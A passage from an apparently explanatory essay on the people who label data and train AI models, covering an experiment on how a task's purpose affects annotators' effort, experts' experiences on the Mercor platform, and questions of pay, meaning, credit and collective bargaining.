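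Workers in the discarded group also knew that nobody would check their labels, so they had no reason to fear rejection. To separate this effect from the lack of purpose, researchers could tell some workers that a computer will score their labels and reject careless ones, and that all the labels will then be deleted. If those workers were careful, having no fear of rejection would explain more of the discarded group's carelessness than the lack of purpose.

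The tumour group's results are similarly hard to interpret. Chandler and Kapelner thanked these workers as well as giving them a purpose, so the extra effort might have come from recognition, task meaning or both.

The stated purpose also didn't have to be true to increase output. Every worker labelled images from the same ten doctored pictures, so cancer researchers presumably had little use for the thousands of labels. A client could get the same increase with a false story, at least until somebody found out.

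#### People who need the money

Chandler and Kapelner expected Indian workers to care less than Americans about the purpose of the work, because earlier research had found that Mechanical Turk was the main source of income for 27% of its Indian workers and 14% of its American ones. But they found no significant difference between the two countries in how the tumour story affected participation or output. With only half the sample in each country, they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people who need the money don't care what their work is for.

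Money clearly mattered as well. Sixteen workers stopped at exactly one dollar, which took 32 images, and nobody stopped at 98 cents.

### From 17 minutes to a job

Other research on meaning at work suggests something similar, but hardly any of it concerns annotation. Chandler and Kapelner based their design on a 2008 laboratory study by Ariely and colleagues, in which students assembled Lego or searched for consecutive letters on sheets of random letters. Ariely and colleagues concluded that work feels meaningful when somebody recognises it and it has a purpose. As in the Mechanical Turk study, it was unclear whether destroying people's work made them do less.

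The students knew they were taking part in a study, and nobody needed the Lego models they built. The Mechanical Turk experiment is better evidence about annotators because its workers thought they were doing an ordinary paid task. But they worked for only about 17 minutes on average, and even the most persistent worker stopped after 2 hours and 35 minutes, having labelled 77 images for $1.90.

The purpose of the work could matter either more or less in a long-term job than in a brief task. After three months, an annotator may barely notice the word "tumour", or her interest may grow if she learns that the software has started to find tumours that doctors missed. She also has time to discover that the purpose was exaggerated, that the client ignores her suggestions, or that the promised promotion doesn't exist. The Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a few cents and left, had no time to discover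 such problems. Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to apply to other short-term work, but not to decisions about which career to follow.

The best evidence they cite about careers comes from Stern (2004), who compared job offers made to recent PhD graduates. Private companies had to offer scientists more money than universities did, apparently because company jobs came with less intellectual freedom, contact with other scientists and recognition. The scientists would give up money for the combination of these three benefits. An annotator who marks cells according to fixed instructions might have a worthy purpose without the intellectual freedom.

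An annotation firm could run a better test cheaply. It could randomly choose half of its teams to receive a monthly message about what the client's model can now do with their labels, then compare the two groups' resignations and accuracy on hidden test items over six months. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because people who sit near each other would talk about the messages.

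### When nobody explains the purpose

Many annotators never learn who their client is or what their labels are for. Workers in the tumour experiment who were given no purpose for the task were in a similar position, and they labelled about a fifth fewer images than the tumour group, with no clear loss of accuracy. If this holds elsewhere, secrecy makes annotators somewhat less willing to work but doesn't necessarily reduce the quality of their labels.

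People who don't know the purpose of their work tend to invent one. One worker in the tumour experiment assumed that the "objects of interest" were cells, which made the task "kind of interesting". In a feature for The Verge, Josh Dzieza describes Ernest, an online tutor whose employer replaced him with a chatbot. Ernest now listens to short recordings at a tenth of their normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each person starts and stops speaking. Nobody has told him the purpose, but because the speakers often say "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, he assumes he is helping AI to hold more natural conversations, and he may well be right.

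An annotator who guesses wrong about what the data is for may also label it wrongly. If Ernest thought the recordings were for subtitles, he might sensibly skip the "huh", which a conversational AI needs to learn from.

Clients have a motive to hide a project's purpose when annotators might object to it. Lindsay, a graphic designer whom Dzieza interviewed, hates generative AI but thinks AI should help to cure cancer. She might happily mark tumour cells but refuse to label illustrations for an image generator. If a client described both only as "objects of interest", she couldn't act on her principles, so purpose matters to an annotator's consent as well as to her motivation.

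She may also need to know what the task involves. Dzieza describes a lawsuit alleging that a man accepted a project from Mercor, then learned he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts and risked losing access to the platform if he refused. No court has established that this happened, but a warning before he accepted would have avoided the problem without revealing the client's name.

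A lab could usually say that recordings will train a voice assistant, or that street images are for a delivery robot, without revealing commercial secrets. This would be harder if the lab were planning to enter a new business, because the purpose itself would be the secret. In that case, the lab could at least list what the labels will not be used for, such as weapons or pornography.

### Teaching an AI your old job

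From January to early October 2026, US companies cited AI more often than any other reason for layoffs, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so this doesn't show how many jobs AI has replaced. But it helps explain why professionals who train AI worry about what they are helping to build.

Katya, the recruit who never learned whose AI she was training, had moved from journalism into content marketing, and AI then took over much of that work. When Mercor invited her to apply, she felt she would be teaching a model to do the worst version of her old job. The idea depressed her, but she needed money for a place to live.

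She then enjoyed the work, telling Dzieza that she had fun with the models, that the pay was very good and that it was "like having a real job". She had been counting on the money for rent, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over.

Katya liked the tasks but disliked what they were for, roughly the reverse of the Indian annotators, who were proud of the purpose of their labels but bored by the labelling. Her job later got worse, though its purpose hadn't changed. A new project was almost identical to the one she had enjoyed, except that she had to write prompts the model would fail on, in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less. She eventually applied to work at a coffee shop, where she expected regular hours and somebody to talk to.

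Job insecurity also made praise mean less on a much larger Mercor project for Meta, called Musen, which had about 5,000 workers at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* quotes a contractor who recalled managers "stressing how happy the client was" before Mercor suddenly closed the project. Lindsay seems to have worked on the same one, tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Mercor then invited her to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour, a 24% pay cut.

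Mercor told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That fairly describes the contract, but it doesn't explain why Mercor had told workers that the Meta project would run until the end of the year.

#### Pride in a profession

A screenwriter and an Indian graduate can do similar annotation work and feel very differently about it. It may be the graduate's first office job, in a fashionable industry, while the screenwriter may see it as evidence that she is losing her profession. Chris, who drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until its producers began using ChatGPT, told Dzieza that he knew award-winning producers and directors who trained AI but kept quiet about it. An aspiring screenwriter said he called himself an AI trainer because it sounded more professional than what he actually did.

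The work can still draw on professional skill. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes it as largely editorial, with journalists judging whether text is clear, accurate and well structured. A reporter who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car and humans to its fuel. The comparison implies that humans are essential, a view the Indian annotators shared, but also that they get used up.

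A linguist whom Dzieza interviewed spent a year writing rubrics based on questions that AI models couldn't answer. Late in 2025, the models began to find the right papers on even the most obscure theories and languages he could think of. He went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. Projects of this kind reward experts for finding a model's weaknesses, so experts run out of work sooner when they do the job well.

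Mercor's founders say they want to prove wrong the executives who think AI can't learn some human skills (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). Recruiters need experts to believe that their judgement is rare and valuable, even though the AI those experts help train is meant to make it common.

#### Should they refuse?

A documentary-maker told one of Dzieza's interviewees that the work was like being handed a shovel and told to dig his own grave. But one person refusing the work makes almost no difference. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If Lindsay refused, somebody else would tag the videos. She would still have lost most of her design work, and she would also be short of rent.

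If all 30,000 illustrators refused together, AI labs might have to slow down or pay more. But illustrators face a coordination problem, because each may be better off accepting the work even if all of them would be better off if nobody did.

Even if Lindsay's contribution is too small for her to feel guilty about, an Indian annotator's isn't necessarily too small for him to be proud of. People are often proud of a small part in something large, such as a vaccination campaign, without thinking it would have failed without them. By the same reasoning, an annotator who thinks the larger project is harmful can reasonably regret her small part in it, even if she couldn't have prevented the harm and needed the money.

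#### Staying useful

Other professionals hope the work will protect them. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes workers who train AI because they think it may be the only way to stay relevant. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who supplements her income through Mercor, found some reassurance in the work. According to Futurism, she said it had "taught me the limitations of AI". A lawyer who knows which contracts a model misreads could use that knowledge in her practice, though the linguist's experience suggests she would have to keep it up to date.

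The work seems to be a poor career in itself. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whose essay Longreads excerpts, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three.

These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to journalists or wrote about their own bad experiences. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month, so he didn't look only for bad experiences. But nobody has asked a representative sample of professionals who train AI whether they feel proud, ashamed or indifferent.

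No experiment shows whether people do worse work when they are training their own replacement. A retail expert told Dzieza that she had secretly used chatbots to help write her prompts after Mercor cut her time for each task from eight hours to three and a half. Resentment may have contributed, but the shorter deadline is enough to explain why she used them.

### Can meaning make up for low pay?

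Economists have long argued that people accept lower wages for work they find worthwhile, just as they demand higher wages for work that is dirty or dangerous. Applied to annotation, the argument goes like this:

1. An annotator who believes in the purpose of her work gets something of value from it besides money.
2. She would therefore accept less money for this job than for an equally demanding job without that purpose.
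3. If she knows the facts and accepts the lower wage, the meaning makes up for the missing money.
4. So low pay for meaningful annotation does not leave her worse off.

The tumour experiment gives some support to the claim that people will accept lower pay for meaningful work. Workers in the tumour group earned an average of $1.34 an hour, 5% less than those who were told no purpose, though this difference could be due to chance. It may also exaggerate how much pay they would give up. The rate fell with each image, so a worker earned an average of 8 cents per image for labelling five but only 5.6 cents for labelling ten. The tumour group labelled more images, so its average hourly pay would have been lower even if everyone had worked at the same speed. These workers chose to continue at lower rates, which suggests that they valued the purpose. But nobody offered them a choice between a meaningful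 task and a better-paid meaningless one.

Even if the 5% figure is right, someone earning $15 an hour would give up only about 75 cents an hour for a purpose as appealing as finding tumours. A purpose worth that much to workers would do little to make up for several hours a week of unpaid waiting, and most annotation has a less appealing one.

The argument also assumes that the annotator has another job to turn down. If a graduate has only one offer, we can't tell from her low salary how much she values the purpose of the work. Even an annotator who would rather label tumours for $14 than invoices for $16 might be unable to pay her rent on $14.

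Among Mercor's experts, money often seems to make up for a lack of meaning instead. Contractors whom Advisor Perspectives interviewed defended the work by pointing to its excellent pay, and one expected never to earn as much again. Economists would predict this if professionals dislike training their replacements and need extra pay to do it. However, the high rates may just reflect what doctors and lawyers can earn elsewhere. The theory also fits poorly with Lindsay, who got $16 despite disliking the work's purpose as much as anyone.

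#### The promise of AI as cheap wages

A harsher view is that annotation firms talk about AI because people who take pride in helping to build it will accept lower pay. If an applicant would want at least $300 a month for ordinary office work but would accept $270 to help build self-driving cars, the firm can mention the cars and save $30 a month.

Some of the Indian evidence fits, since firms used AI to attract recruits, preferred cheaper beginners and didn't pay for overtime. An annotator who thinks a child's life may depend on her labels is also less likely to leave an image half finished at six o'clock. Out of pride, she gives the firm unpaid hours that a bored colleague might refuse.

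But Wang and colleagues didn't compare salaries at annotation firms with those at other offices, so they can't show that the annotators accepted lower pay because the work involved AI. In Nairobi, Sama's recruits earned more than similar applicants who didn't get a referral. Firms may pay little for annotation mainly because many graduates need jobs, and might pay just as little if the work had nothing to do with AI.

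Most of the Indian annotators were still proud that AI depended on their data, even though most of those who had hoped to become engineers had learned that they probably wouldn't. If recruitment alone had produced this pride, it should have faded when the career prospects did. A sceptic could reply that people who are stuck in a job have a good reason to find something to like about it.

A firm that tells annotators "Your labels will help cars recognise pedestrians" may be telling the truth, and hearing it does no harm to an annotator who cares about it. But "This job is your way into AI engineering" was false for nearly everyone Wang and colleagues interviewed, and it could lead a graduate to turn down a job with better prospects. A firm can fairly be blamed for that false promise, but it doesn't have to hide what the labels are for. Telling annotators about that purpose becomes a problem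 only when the firm uses it as a reason not to pay for the hours they work.

Researchers could measure the discount directly by working with a firm to advertise the same job in comparable towns at several salaries, mentioning AI in half of the advertisements. If the AI version attracted as many suitable applicants at $270 a month as the plain version did at $300, the promise of AI work would be worth $30 a month to the firm. Both versions would have to describe the daily tasks honestly so that the researchers didn't repeat the deception they were studying.

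### Credit and a say

Wang and colleagues interviewed twelve people whose work relied on labelled data. Only one came from a company that told annotators what their labels had achieved, by updating them on how much its model had improved. Only two of the twelve saw no need for contact between clients and annotators, and others thought that knowing more about how annotators worked would improve the data. But the interviewees paid an annotation firm to handle contact with annotators.

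Sending annotators an update takes little effort, but its value depends on how specific it is. "The client is delighted" could describe any project, as the Musen workers discovered. If an annotator heard instead that "the model used to miss a third of cyclists at night and now misses a tenth," she would know which of her boxes mattered, and she might label the next cyclist more carefully.

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotation firms and clients hold talks, share skills and let annotators see the AI systems that use their labels. They also want the documents that accompany published datasets to describe the working conditions of the people who labelled them. This would give annotators credit as a group and could help buyers notice when a dataset came from people with impossible targets. They did not test these ideas, and annotators might reasonably prefer higher pay to talks.

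Experts on platforms often can't claim credit for their work, because confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose. One Mercor agreement lets them say little more than that they used their expertise to improve a leading lab's models. Matthew McMullen, an executive in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that the secrecy also keeps pay down, because workers can't ask for what their work is worth without being able to prove what they have done.

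A platform could solve much of this with a signed reference that gives the annotator's field, hours and accuracy but not the client's name. Katya could then have shown a new platform that she already knew how to write a good rubric. Platforms may hesitate to provide references because a good one would also help annotators leave.

Having a say is different from getting credit. The client could have avoided the dispute about dry grass by asking the annotators to label 50 images first and list anything the guidelines left unclear. The client would still have made the final decision, but it would have had to explain why the gravel mattered, and someone who spends all day looking at roadsides might have kept it from adopting a bad rule.

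Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Dzieza that people who produce data may need organisations similar to unions, with some collective ownership of the data, so that companies can't get them to undercut each other on price. Such an organisation could bargain over credit and advance notice as well as pay, but it would be hard to build. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, points out that a data company, unlike Uber, which needs drivers in the city, can replace annotators who organise in one place with people somewhere else.
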